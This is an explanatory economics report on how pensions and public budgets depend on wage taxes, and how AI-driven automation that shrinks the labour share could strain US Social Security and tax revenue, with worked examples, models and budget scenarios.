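# Paying for pensions and public income when machines produce most output

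## How production pays for pensions and public budgets today

Governments in rich countries pay for pensions, health care, schools and most other public services out of taxes, the largest part of which comes from people's pay. Employers usually deduct income tax from wages and send it to the tax office, and in most countries employers and workers also pay social security contributions on those wages. Labour income is "the main financing base for social protection in most countries", according to the OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026). The OECD, a group of 38 mostly industrialised countries, uses "social protection" to mean pensions, health care, unemployment benefits and similar support.

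The arrangement depends on wages remaining a large share of the economy's income. If machines came to do most of the work, output could rise while total pay shrank, and the taxes and contributions on that pay would shrink too. There would still be bread, medicines and nursing-home beds, but governments would need another way to get pensioners the money to buy them, through taxes on profits, spending or land, or income from state-owned assets. Otherwise, they would have to pay out less.

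### Wages, normal returns and rent

Everything an economy produces ends up as somebody's income. For example, a bakery might sell $400,000 of bread a year and spend $200,000 on flour, electricity and other supplies. The remaining $200,000 is the value the bakery adds. Its staff get $140,000 of that in wages. The owner has put $500,000 into ovens and fittings and could earn 6% a year on that money in another business of similar risk, so the bakery is worth the investment only if it earns the owner $30,000 a year. Economists call this the normal return. The last $30,000 is economic rent, meaning income above the normal return. The bakery would not earn it if other food shops could open in the same busy railway station. The station's landlord could raise the lease by almost $30,000 a year and the bakery would stay open.

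Taxes affect the two kinds of capital income differently. If the government took the whole $30,000 of rent, the owner would still make 6% and would have no reason to leave. A second bakery, on an ordinary street, earns only the normal return. A tax that took half of that return would leave its owner with 3%, and the next person thinking of buying ovens might well decide against it. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the general point that a tax on rents has no efficiency cost, while a tax on normal returns distorts how much capital people build up. Its examples of sources of rent include unimproved land, rights to use the radio spectrum, and datasets that no competitor can reproduce.

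In real accounts, rent is hard to tell apart from an ordinary return, mostly because of risk. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into each of ten new medicines. Nine fail, and the tenth pays back $106 million. Seen alone, the tenth appears to earn an enormous rent. But across all ten, the investor put in $100 million and got back $106 million, an ordinary 6% return. A 10% tax on the winner's profit, with no relief for the nine failures, would leave the investor with less than $100 million. Korinek and Lockwood make the same objection to simple rent taxes, which work cleanly only if the government compensates losses as fully as it taxes gains, and that is difficult to arrange.

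National income is the total income generated by all producers in a country. The labour share is the part that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of assets, as normal returns or rents. In the station bakery, the labour share is 70% and the capital share is 30%.

Productivity, or output per hour of human work, is different from the labour share. If a better oven doubled the bakery's added value while the same staff worked the same hours, productivity would double. The labour share would stay at 70% if wages also doubled, but would fall to 35% if wages stayed the same.

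Published labour shares differ a good deal depending on whether they count depreciation, the money owners must spend to replace worn-out equipment, as part of income. *AI, Automation and Taxation* (Bastani and Waldenström, 2024) excludes it and finds labour shares of 70 to 90% in a sample of OECD countries in both 1995 and 2021. Including it lowers the share. If wages are 60 out of an output of 100 and replacing equipment takes 16, the labour share is 60% with depreciation included and 71% without it. Whether the share will fall much further is disputed.

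### How much public revenue rests on wages

A tax base is whatever a government levies a tax on. Some bases are flows, such as a year's wages, profits or spending. Others are stocks, such as the value of a plot of land on a given day. Rich countries raise nearly all their tax revenue in five ways:

- Personal income tax falls on individuals' wages, pensions, business earnings, interest, dividends and rents.
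- Social security contributions, which Americans call payroll taxes, fall mainly on earnings.
- Companies pay corporate income tax on their profits.
- Shoppers pay taxes on spending: value added tax (VAT) in most countries, sales taxes in the United States, and extra duties on goods such as fuel and tobacco.
- Owners of homes, land and other property pay property taxes.

The mix varies by country. The figures below cover all levels of government in 2023, the latest year for which the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) has final data on every member.

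| | All taxes, % of GDP | Personal income tax, % of taxes | Social security contributions, % of taxes | Corporate income tax, % of taxes | Taxes on spending, % of taxes | Property taxes, % of taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.6 | 40.0 | 23.5 | 8.6 | 16.6 | 11.3 |
| Germany | 37.3 | 26.4 | 38.4 | 6.0 | 26.7 | 2.5 |
| Japan | 33.7 | 18.3 | 39.1 | 13.9 | 20.3 | 8.2 |
| United Kingdom | 35.0 | 30.2 | 19.1 | 9.7 | 30.2 | 10.5 |
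| OECD average | 33.7 | 23.7 | 25.5 | 11.9 | 31.3 | 5.1 |

Personal income tax and social security contributions together make up about 64% of tax revenue in the United States, 65% in Germany, 57% in Japan and 49% in the United Kingdom. These figures overstate the share that comes from wages, because people also pay income tax on other kinds of income. In the 29 member countries that gave the OECD (2025) a breakdown, personal income tax averaged 8.6% of GDP. Employees' earnings supplied 6.0 points of that, or about 70%, and individuals' capital income supplied only half a point. If the 70% share is applied to the OECD average in the table and social security contributions are added, roughly 42% of all tax revenue comes directly from wages. The full share is larger, because workers also pay VAT and sales tax out of their wages.

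Denmark levies almost no social security contributions but still relies on wages for public revenue. It has one of the highest tax takes in the OECD, and its income tax on employees' earnings came to 17.1% of GDP in 2023, more than in any other country in the breakdown.

The US federal government, which runs the national pension system and has no VAT, relies even more heavily on pay. It collected $5.4 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Of that, 52.7% was individual income tax, 33.5% was social insurance taxes and 7.1% was corporate income tax, according to Treasury data compiled by the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress.

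Roughly two thirds to three quarters of this is a tax on labour, depending on how one counts. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, put the share at about three quarters using 2023 data, counting all payroll taxes and the four fifths of income tax that does not come from business and investment income. The same method gives 76% on the 2026 figures. It counts retirement income as labour income, although part of what a retiree draws from a savings account is investment return. A narrower measure counts the money that arrives through withholding, mostly from paychecks. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Budget Summary with Adjusted Differences Report* (2025), that was $3,509 billion out of $5,235 billion in fiscal 2025, or 67%, before refunds.

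Taxes do not cover all U.S. federal spending. The government spent $7.4 trillion in fiscal 2026 and ran a deficit of $1.99 trillion, the largest in five years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Borrowing can cover a shortfall for a few bad years, but it is an expensive way to replace a lasting loss of revenue. Servicing the existing debt already cost $1.36 trillion that year.

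So far there is little sign of governments relying less on wages for revenue. Between 2011 and 2023, the share of income tax that came from employees' earnings fell in 19 of the 29 countries in the OECD breakdown, mostly because capital income brought in more tax. But income tax on those earnings rose as a share of GDP in 18 of the 29. In 2024, social security contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of the 36 countries with data.

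How much pensions depend on wages varies with how a country pays for them. In a pay-as-you-go pension, current workers' contributions go straight to retirees, and the workers are promised the same treatment later. US Social Security works largely this way. It paid out $1,667 billion in fiscal 2026, while social insurance taxes, which also fund part of Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, brought in $1,812 billion. In a funded pension, workers or their employers save and invest in advance, and retirees live on the returns and the sale of the assets. Both kinds of pensioner consume what people and machines currently produce, but pay-as-you-go pensioners have a claim on other people's wages, while funded pensioners have a claim on capital.

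### The example economy

In a simple example of how automation affects public revenue, an economy produces output of 100, of which workers receive 60 as wages and owners receive 40 as capital income. The government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. Automation then doubles output to 200, while wages fall to 20, capital income rises to 180, and tax rates stay the same.

| | Before automation | After automation |
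|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Capital income | 40 | 180 |
| Tax on wages at 30% | 18 | 6 |
| Tax on capital income at 15% | 6 | 27 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 33 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 24% | 16.5% |

The tax rates are round numbers close to real ones. Across the OECD in 2025, income tax and contributions, less cash benefits, equalled 35.1% of the cost of employing an average single worker (The Irish Times, 2026, *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries*).

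The capital rate is harder to check, because no single tax falls on all capital income. In the United States, corporate income tax plus a fifth of personal income tax came to a little over 4% of GDP in 2023, and property taxes bring the total to about 7%. If capital income is 40% of GDP, as in the example, the rate is between roughly 11% and 18%. Before automation, wages supply 18 of the 24 in revenue, or three quarters, the same share that Korinek and Lockwood find for the federal government.

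Revenue falls as a share of output because income has moved from the heavily taxed group to the lightly taxed one. At these rates, revenue as a share of output is 15% plus 0.15 times the labour share. Each ten-point drop in the labour share lowers revenue by 1.5% of output, so the drop here, from 60% to 10%, lowers it by 7.5%. If the government taxed wages and capital income at the same rate, the split between them would not affect revenue.

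How bad this is depends on what the government has to pay for. The amount of revenue has risen from 24 to 33. If prices have not changed, the government could buy the same things as before and have 9 left over. If pensions and public services had to keep pace with output, it would need 48 and be 15 short.

The old list of public spending would also be less likely to be enough. Workers' take-home pay falls from 42 before automation to 14 afterwards, so many more people would need support. Take-home pay and the public budget together fall from 66 to 47, although the economy produces twice as much. Owners' income after tax rises from 34 to 153.

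These sums are by type of income, and one person can receive several types. A nurse with a retirement account, for example, receives both wages and capital income. Bastani and Waldenström argue that if pension funds for ordinary workers hold much of the stock in AI companies, rising profits need not widen the gap in disposable incomes by much. The example economy could be comfortable or very unequal, depending on who owns the capital that earns the 180.

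After automation, output would be twice as large, so the economy could produce enough for good pensions. The difficulty is who would have a claim to that output. Most working people now get their claim through wages, and taxes on those wages pay for much of what pensioners receive. If wages were a tenth of output, people who own little would need another claim. Taxes on capital, land or spending, publicly owned funds and a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) are different ways of providing or paying for one.

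## When automation shrinks the wage share, and when it does not

The example assumes an economy where automation doubles output and wages fall from 60 to 20. Better machines do not always have that effect. The outcome depends on how easily they can replace people and on whether any necessary work remains that only people can do.

### Machines that need workers and machines that replace them

Suppose a construction firm has ten excavators and ten drivers. If it rents ten more, they stand idle because each needs a driver. The rental companies have to cut their prices to find customers, while drivers are now scarce and can ask for more pay. But if the new excavators drive themselves, the firm can dig twice as much with the same ten drivers. Rental prices hold up, and most of the extra income goes to the machines' owners.

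The elasticity of substitution measures this difference. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 20% more, it is 2. A standard formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, links the elasticity to the split of income. It combines machines (K) and labour (L) into output (Y):

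Y = (aK^r + bL^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity, and a and b are fixed weights. If machines and workers each earn what an extra unit of them adds to output, capital income divided by wages equals (a/b) × (K/L)^r. When σ is below one, r is negative, so more machines per worker raise the labour share, and when σ is above one, they lower it.

The table applies the formula to the example economy, which starts with output of 100 and wages of 60. The number of machines quadruples and the number of workers stays the same.

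| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Wages | Capital income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 143 | 122 | 20 | 86% |
| 1 | 174 | 104 | 70 | 60% |
| 2 | 196 | 84 | 112 | 43% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 220 | 60 | 160 | 27% |

Total pay never falls, even in the bottom row, where the labour share drops by more than half. With an elasticity of 2, workers get a much smaller share of income but earn 40% more than before. In this formula, adding more of the same machines cannot cut wages from 60 to 20. Wages can fall that far only if machines become able to do work that people were doing, and do it for less.

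In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht points out that most estimates put the elasticity in existing economies well below one, but he finds it plausible that AI will push it higher.

### Three cases for AI

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses the CES formula twice. The first combines physical capital, which includes computers and robots, with instructions for running it. These complement each other, and output requires both, just as a delivery requires a lorry and a driver. The second combines the instructions supplied by people and by AI. The paper assumes that the supply of AI grows faster than the supply of human work, then varies how easily AI can replace people.

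If AI remains a tool that needs a person to use it, the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers is below one. A hospital whose software drafts ten times as many X-ray reports still has a limited number of radiologists to check them. As AI becomes plentiful and cheap, its owners' share of income rises for a while and then shrinks towards zero. Workers and the owners of physical capital eventually split income in stable proportions.

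If AI can do some essential tasks alone but not others, workers move to the tasks that still need them. Output rises by much more than when AI is only a tool, and the share going to AI's owners may stay high for longer. In the long run, however, AI's share still falls towards zero and workers keep a stable share, just as when AI is only a tool.

If AI can do every essential task, the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is above one, and labour's share of income tends to zero. The share going to AI software also tends to zero, perhaps after a temporary surge, because all copies of a program have to run on a limited number of computers and robots. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of that hardware.

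Total pay could also fall. Growiec and colleagues expect workers whose jobs can be fully automated to earn only what it costs a machine to do the same tasks. A translator who charges $40 for an hour's work could not keep charging that if a program did the same work for $2. In the example economy, where wages are down by two thirds, this has happened to many people and too few better-paid jobs have replaced the old ones.

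### When one task still needs people

Machines could do nine tenths of the work and leave the labour share intact because of Baumol's cost disease. In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet needs as many musicians, playing for as long, as when the piece was written. Musicians' pay has risen anyway, because otherwise they would take other jobs. Concerts have therefore become more expensive relative to goods that factories make ever more efficiently. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI, and Growiec and colleagues cite their work for the case of partial automation.

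Suppose an economy makes one product, and each unit takes ten one-hour tasks. With 100 hours of work available, it makes 10 units, and all the income is wages. Then engineers build machines that can do nine of the ten tasks. Everyone moves to the tenth, and output rises to 100 units. Wages now depend on how much the machines' owners charge.

| Price of one machine task, as a share of an hour's pay | Output | Wages | Labour share |
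|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 100% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 50% | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| 10% | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| 1% | 100 | 92 | 92% |

At first, wages buy no more than before and the labour share falls to 10%. As the machines get cheaper, human labour comes to make up most of the product's cost, and most of the income goes to workers again.

The recovery depends on strong assumptions. Buyers must need the tenth task and be unwilling to accept a machine version of it. Displaced workers must be able to do that task, which is doubtful if it is something like surgery. The machines' owners must also compete on price, since a monopolist could go on charging nearly an hour's pay for each task. Even if all of this holds, the wage share falls before it recovers, so a pension system that relies on wage taxes would have to get through the years when the share is 10% and 18%.

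Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel predicted in an essay that the labour share would fall to zero, but Albrecht doubts this. For it to happen, either workers must have no advantage in anything or capital must keep growing faster than labour forever. Investors will keep adding capital only while it earns enough to cover wear and obsolescence plus the 3 to 5% a year that savers want for waiting. If returns eventually drop below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with a capital share of 50, 60 or 70%. Growiec and colleagues assume that capital keeps growing, which explains much of the difference between their forecast and Albrecht's.

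According to Albrecht, rapid progress may itself discourage some investment in machines, because it makes equipment obsolete sooner. A $100,000 robot that loses a tenth of its value in a year has to earn $15,000 that year to give its owner a 5% return. If it loses half its value, it has to earn $55,000. But this protects workers less than it might seem, because the robot loses value when a newer one does the same work for less, and workers have to compete with the newer one.

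Whether the wage share falls to zero matters less for public revenue than for theory, because a capital share of 70% would already halve the wage share in the example economy.

### What the figures show so far

Workers received 52.7% of the output of US businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay across the whole economy was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, and that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. That share was 51.9% in 2024 and usually in the mid-to-high 50s in the postwar decades, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Social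 Security and the Vanishing Paycheck*.

Hourly pay for workers outside farming still rose 0.7% after inflation over the year to the third quarter, while their productivity rose 2.4%. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous 12 years but close to the average since 1947. It rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, but one quarter is too short to show a new trend.

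AI cannot explain most of the decline in the labour share, because much of it came before AI was in wide use. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in a November speech that the US share stayed between 60 and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Barr listed three explanations from economic research: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries with fewer competitors, and weaker bargaining power. The decline sped up after the pandemic and was especially steep over the past year, which is at least consistent with AI playing a growing part. Jayakumar (2026), in *Capital versus Labor Share of Income*, quotes a review in which the economist Loukas Karabarbounis documents the decline in other countries too.

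Job losses from AI are still hard to find in national data. In a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) saw little evidence of displacement across the economy but some evidence that young workers were finding it harder to enter certain jobs. Total hours worked outside farming were 0.2% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Employers blamed AI for 49,135 of the 300,749 job cuts they announced in the first four months of 2026, according to AllMind's *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate profits soar*, an automated summary of an article on a socialist news site. Even if that count is right, it is tiny next to a workforce of roughly 160 million, and companies have their own reasons for choosing which cause to announce.

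Sceptics argue that the labour share has hardly fallen when measured properly. *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Michel, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, subtracts depreciation and taxes from national income and finds the share close to its historical average of 69%. Subtracting depreciation makes sense here, because money spent on replacing worn-out computers is not income that the government could tax instead of wages. Barr replies that a downward trend remains after adjusting for changes in how statisticians assign income to labour and capital. Profits, which companies calculate after subtracting depreciation, also point to a real shift. *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026) reports that corporate profits after tax were 12.2% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, against 5.8% in 2000. Unless other capital income, such as interest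 and rent, shrank by as much, depreciation cannot fully explain the fall in the labour share.

A second objection is that even if the share falls, it would have to fall a long way to hurt the budget. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, starts with a labour share of 57% and federal revenue of $4.7 trillion. Because the economy grows, the share would have to drop to about 52% in one year to push revenue below $4.7 trillion. For revenue to be still at that level in year ten, the share would have to drop to about 21%. Over the past 73 years, it has fallen by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year.

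That is a very low bar for a healthy budget. ITIF's figures imply growth of a little over 4% a year, including inflation, so the test is whether the government collects as many dollars as it did ten years earlier, when each dollar bought more. With a labour share of 21%, revenue on ITIF's formula would be about 11% of GDP, down from 17%. The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that income moving from workers to owners brings in no extra tax.

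ITIF also expects displaced workers to find new occupations, as they did after earlier waves of technology. They may well do so, but automation can lower the labour share without reducing the total number of jobs, according to the INET article, which cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. This happens when automation takes over tasks faster than the economy creates new tasks in which people have the advantage.

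### The most a wage tax can raise

If the labour share did fall a long way, governments could try to make up the lost revenue by taxing the remaining wages more heavily. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the limit of that strategy. They write the capital share as α and the labour share as 1 − α. People work less when they keep less of their pay, and the elasticity of labour supply, ε, measures how much less. With ε = 0.5, a 10% cut in the part of each dollar that workers keep reduces the amount they work by about 5%.

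At a tax rate t, the amount of work is proportional to (1 − t)^ε. Output falls by less than work does, because the machines are still there, so it is proportional to (1 − t)^(ε(1−α)). Revenue is the tax rate times wages, or t × (1 − α) × output. Raising the rate takes a bigger slice of a shrinking total, and revenue peaks at t = 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)). Multiplying that rate by the labour share gives the most a wage tax can collect, as a share of output:

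(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

With ε = 0.5, the ceiling comes down as follows.

| Capital share | Tax rate that raises the most | Most a wage tax can raise, % of output |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 91% | 18% |
| 90% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 95% | 98% | 4.9% |

With a labour share below about 40%, even the highest-yielding wage tax could not by itself raise the third of GDP that rich countries now collect in taxes. Taxes that fall directly on wages now bring in roughly 14% of GDP. With a labour share of 15%, governments would have to take 93% of people's pay to collect the same share of GDP. In the example economy, a 95% wage tax after automation would bring in about 17, less than the 18 that a 30% tax raised before.

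How strongly people respond to taxes makes little difference to the ceiling once wages are a small share of output. At a capital share of 95%, doubling ε to 1 lowers the ceiling only from 4.9% to 4.8%. Some of the simplifications matter more. Korinek and Lockwood hold the capital stock and taxes on spending constant. Their production function also has an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, so the formula takes the labour share as given and cannot forecast how far it will fall. The tax rates needed to reach the ceiling are also far higher than a government is likely to try, so the practical limit is lower.

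However, the ceiling is a share of output, and output might be much larger. If output grew tenfold while the capital share rose to 95%, a wage tax could still raise almost as much in real terms as the maximum possible at today's shares. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that total pay could rise or fall, but they still see a reason to find other revenue, because economists' standard measures of social welfare give weight to relative inequality.

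## What automation does to pension systems

In a pay-as-you-go pension, this year's contributions pay for this year's pensions. Suppose N workers earn an average wage of W and each pays a share c of it, while R pensioners receive an average pension of P. Contributions then come to c × W × N and pensions to P × R. Setting the two equal gives the contribution rate:

c = (P / W) × (R / N)

P / W is the replacement rate, the average pension as a fraction of the average wage. R / N is the number of pensioners per worker. Output does not appear in the formula, so an economy can produce twice as much and still need the same contribution rate, or a higher one.

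In the example economy, 60 workers earn 1 each and 20 pensioners receive 0.45 each. With one pensioner for every three workers and a replacement rate of 45%, the contribution rate is 15%. Contributions total 9, half of the 18 the government collects from wages.

After automation, total wages fall to 20. If only 20 people still work, at the old wage, there is one pensioner per worker, and paying each pensioner the same 0.45 takes 45% of wages. If all 60 people keep their jobs at a third of the old pay, there are still three workers per pensioner, but a pension of 0.45 is now 135% of the average wage. Each worker covers a third of that, which is again 45% of pay. With the other wage taxes added, the government would take 60% of people's pay.

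If pensions doubled along with output, they would cost 18, or 90% of wages. Even the highest-yielding wage tax could raise only about 17 in this economy.

A tax on capital income could cover the difference at a much lower rate. If workers kept paying 15% of their wages, they would contribute 3. Paying the old pensions would take another 6, or about 3.3% of the capital income of 180. If pensions had doubled, it would take 15 instead of 6, or about 8.3%. Owners would pay this on top of the 15% tax they already pay in the example.

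The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) explains how the same arithmetic applies to US Social Security, officially called Old-Age, Survivors, and Disability Insurance (OASDI). In 2025 there were 38 beneficiaries for every 100 workers, and this year's benefits cost 15.4% of taxable wages. These figures imply an average benefit of about 40% of average taxable earnings. The Trustees expect lower birth rates and longer lives to raise the ratio to 54 beneficiaries per 100 workers by 2085, and the cost to 20.5% of taxable wages. If a third of today's jobs disappeared, the ratio would immediately rise to 57 per 100.

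Governments with ageing populations are already adjusting each part of the formula. The OECD's *Old-age pensions* gives examples: South Korea is raising its contribution rate from 9% to 13% by 2033, Czechia is reducing the pension that people earn for each year of work, and Denmark will raise its pension age from 69 to 70 from 2040. A higher pension age adds workers and reduces the number of pensioners when jobs are plentiful, but it does much less if employers have no use for the extra workers. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, suggest that if AI left too few jobs, the United States might lower its pension age to free some up. One motive for creating Social Security in the 1930s was to encourage older workers to leave scarce jobs.

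### Pensions that follow wages, prices or output

Indexation rules set how a payment rises over time, and US Social Security uses two. When someone retires, the Social Security Administration scales up their past earnings in line with the national average wage. A person who earned the average wage of $30,000 in a past year gets credit for about $70,000 if the average is now $70,000. New pensions therefore follow wages. Once a pension has started, it rises each year only with consumer prices, and it stays the same if prices do not rise.

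The table shows what the second rule does to a pension that starts at 40% of the average wage.

| Growth in the average wage after inflation, per year | Pension as a share of the average wage after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 27% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0% | 40% |
| −2% | 60% |

In every row the pension buys as much after 20 years as on the first day, but the burden on workers differs greatly. Older pensions take a shrinking share of workers' pay when wages grow quickly and a growing share when wages fall.

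In the example economy, wages fall by two thirds while output doubles, so the size of pensions depends almost entirely on the index used to adjust them. The next table assumes that prices and the number of pensioners stay the same.

| What pensions follow | Total pensions after automation | Share of output | Contribution rate if wages pay for everything | Extra tax on capital income if workers keep paying 15% |
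|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 3 | 1.5% | 15% | none |
| Prices | 9 | 4.5% | 45% | 3.3% |
| Output | 18 | 9% | 90% | 8.3% |

If pensions follow wages, the system stays in balance without reform, but pensioners lose two thirds of their income while the economy doubles. A finance ministry that looks only at the pension accounts would miss this loss.

The US rules would produce a result between the first two rows. People who had already retired would keep their pensions, so the total would start near 9 and contributions would have to be very high. As new pensioners with lower benefits replaced them over two or three decades, the total would fall towards 3. People who had been out of work for years would receive even less, because they would have fewer earnings on their record. Dynan and colleagues note that this would happen unless Congress changed the benefit formula.

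Slovenia is gradually shifting its pension formula from wages towards prices, which saves money because wages usually rise faster. If automation pushed wages down, the change would instead protect pensioners and cost the government more.

### How large the US shortfall already is

Social Security would run a deficit even if AI had no effect on wages. It cost $1,609 billion in 2025 and took in $1,449 billion, including interest. The difference came out of a reserve that held $2,561 billion at the end of the year.

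The Social Security Trustees expect the retirement part of that reserve to run out in late 2032, after which revenue would cover 78% of promised pensions. Disability insurance has its own, healthy fund. Combined, the two funds would last until 2034 and could then pay 83% of promised benefits. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College (2026) points out that merging them would require a change in the law, so Congress has to act by 2032.

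Over the next 75 years, the gap averages 4.42% of taxable wages, or about 1.5% of GDP. Closing it from this year would require raising the payroll tax from 12.4% to 16.65%, cutting all benefits by 25.2%, or some combination of the two. Waiting until 2034 would raise the required tax rate to 17.3% or the required benefit cut to 28.5%.

Last year's estimate of the gap was 3.82%. Most of the increase comes from the Trustees lowering the birth rate they assume from 1.9 to 1.75 children per woman. They also raised assumed annual growth in real earnings by 0.28 percentage points until 2035, but raised assumed productivity growth by only 0.05 points, so they now expect pay to do better relative to output than they did before. Over the past year, pay has risen much more slowly than productivity, and automation could widen that difference.

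Forecasters have been wrong about the wage base before. Congress last overhauled Social Security in 1983, in a reform meant to last 75 years. Edwards (2026), in *1983 v. 2032*, attributes much of the reform's failure to wage inequality. People pay Social Security tax only on earnings up to a cap, which was $35,700 in 1983 and rises with average wages. In 1983, 6% of workers earned more than the cap, and the tax covered 90% of all wages. By 2000 the earnings of that top 6% had grown 62%, against 17% for everyone else, so a larger share of pay was above the cap. The tax now covers 82.5% of wages.

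Edwards estimates that the difference cost Social Security $112 billion in 2025, based on payroll tax revenue of $1,233 billion. The Trustees put that revenue at $1,323 billion, which would make the loss about $120 billion. Either amount equals most of last year's deficit.

The average wage grew 28% by 2000, close to the 24% forecast in 1983. The payroll tax base eroded because a larger share of earnings was above the taxable cap. A shift from wages to profits would also erode the base, but raising the cap could not reverse it.

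### What faster growth would do

Faster wage growth helps Social Security only a little. In *The Long-Term Outlook for Social Security*, an analysis for the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, Shin adds 0.1 percentage points a year to real wage growth, phased in over 20 years. The average wage is 7% higher by 2100, but the 75-year gap shrinks only from 4.20% to 4.05% of taxable wages, a reduction of about 4%, and the reserve still runs out in 2034. Higher pay brings in more contributions, but because pensions are indexed to wages, it also raises the pensions of everyone who retires later. The system gains only because pensions grow more slowly than wages after retirement.

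An extra 0.1 points a year is small, although Shin describes it as more than doubling the gains from generative AI already in the model. If the effect grew in proportion, an extra 0.5 points would close a little under a fifth of the gap.

Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, makes the same point about indexation and adds that if AI improves medicine, people will draw pensions for longer. Riedl's judgement, which is not based on a model, is that the other effects on Social Security would roughly cancel out and longer lives would modestly worsen its finances.

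Dynan and colleagues modelled four 30-year scenarios for the whole federal budget. They start from projections by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175%. They add faster growth in total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years, % of GDP |
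|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO projection | – | – | – | 175 |
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | none | Everyone, in proportion to current income | 136 |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | none | The top fifth, from capital and work | 126 |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth, from capital and work | 126 |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 126 |
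| Same growth as "capital wins", but shared with workers in the top fifth | 1 point | 6% | The top fifth, from capital and work | 81 |

When everyone gains, debt ends up 39 points lower, and 30 of those points come from programmes that grow more slowly than GDP, including pensions already being paid. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would accept this slower growth. Revenue and most kinds of spending other than pensions and health care have shown no trend relative to GDP for decades, so if Congress kept to that pattern, part of the reduction in debt would disappear.

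Debt is lower when the top fifth receives all the extra income, because those households pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6% for all households. This does not account for any pressure to spend more on everyone else.

The last two rows show why growth that goes only to capital helps the budget less. The "capital wins" scenario ends with debt at 126% of GDP, no better than the scenarios in which AI adds half as much to productivity growth but people in the top fifth also earn more from work. Dynan and colleagues estimate the tax on the extra capital income as follows:

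- Half of it comes from new investments that earn only the normal return. The tax on these is about 10%, because businesses can write off most of the cost of equipment.
- The other half comes from existing assets and from profits above the normal return. Companies pay 21% on those profits. Shareholders pay about 9% on what remains, because many delay selling their shares, and heirs never pay tax on gains made before they inherited. The two taxes together take about 28%.
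- The average of 10% and 28% is 19%. Allowing for evasion brings it down to 15%.

That is 42% below the 25.9% which the same households pay on their income overall, so the extra growth brings in 42% less revenue.

The estimate is sensitive to these guesses, especially the even split between normal returns and larger profits. If AI companies earned mostly large profits, the tax rate would be nearer 28% and the penalty would disappear. The scenario is also much milder than the example economy. GDP rises 35% and capital receives all of the increase, which would cut a labour share of 60% to about 44%.

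The Budget Lab at Yale University found a similar effect over a shorter period. In its rapid-growth scenario, AI raises federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, in 2030. The gain would be roughly twice as large if capital and labour kept their 2026 shares of income, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion in 2030, about ten times the $216 billion gain, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

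Supporting displaced workers could use up much of the fiscal gain from AI. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* describes an earlier Budget Lab exercise in which productivity grows 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% over the past decade. Without AI, federal debt reaches 118% of GDP in 2035. With faster growth and full employment, it stays at about 100%. If many people leave the workforce and each receives $5,500 a year, similar to unemployment benefits now, debt reaches 108%. If each receives $42,000, the average value of retirement benefits, it reaches 112%, which is still lower than without AI.

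Economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis calculate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual US deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2% by 2036 (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash 2026, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*). But longer lives, lower taxes on capital income, fewer people in work, higher interest rates and an arms race could reverse more than half of that improvement.

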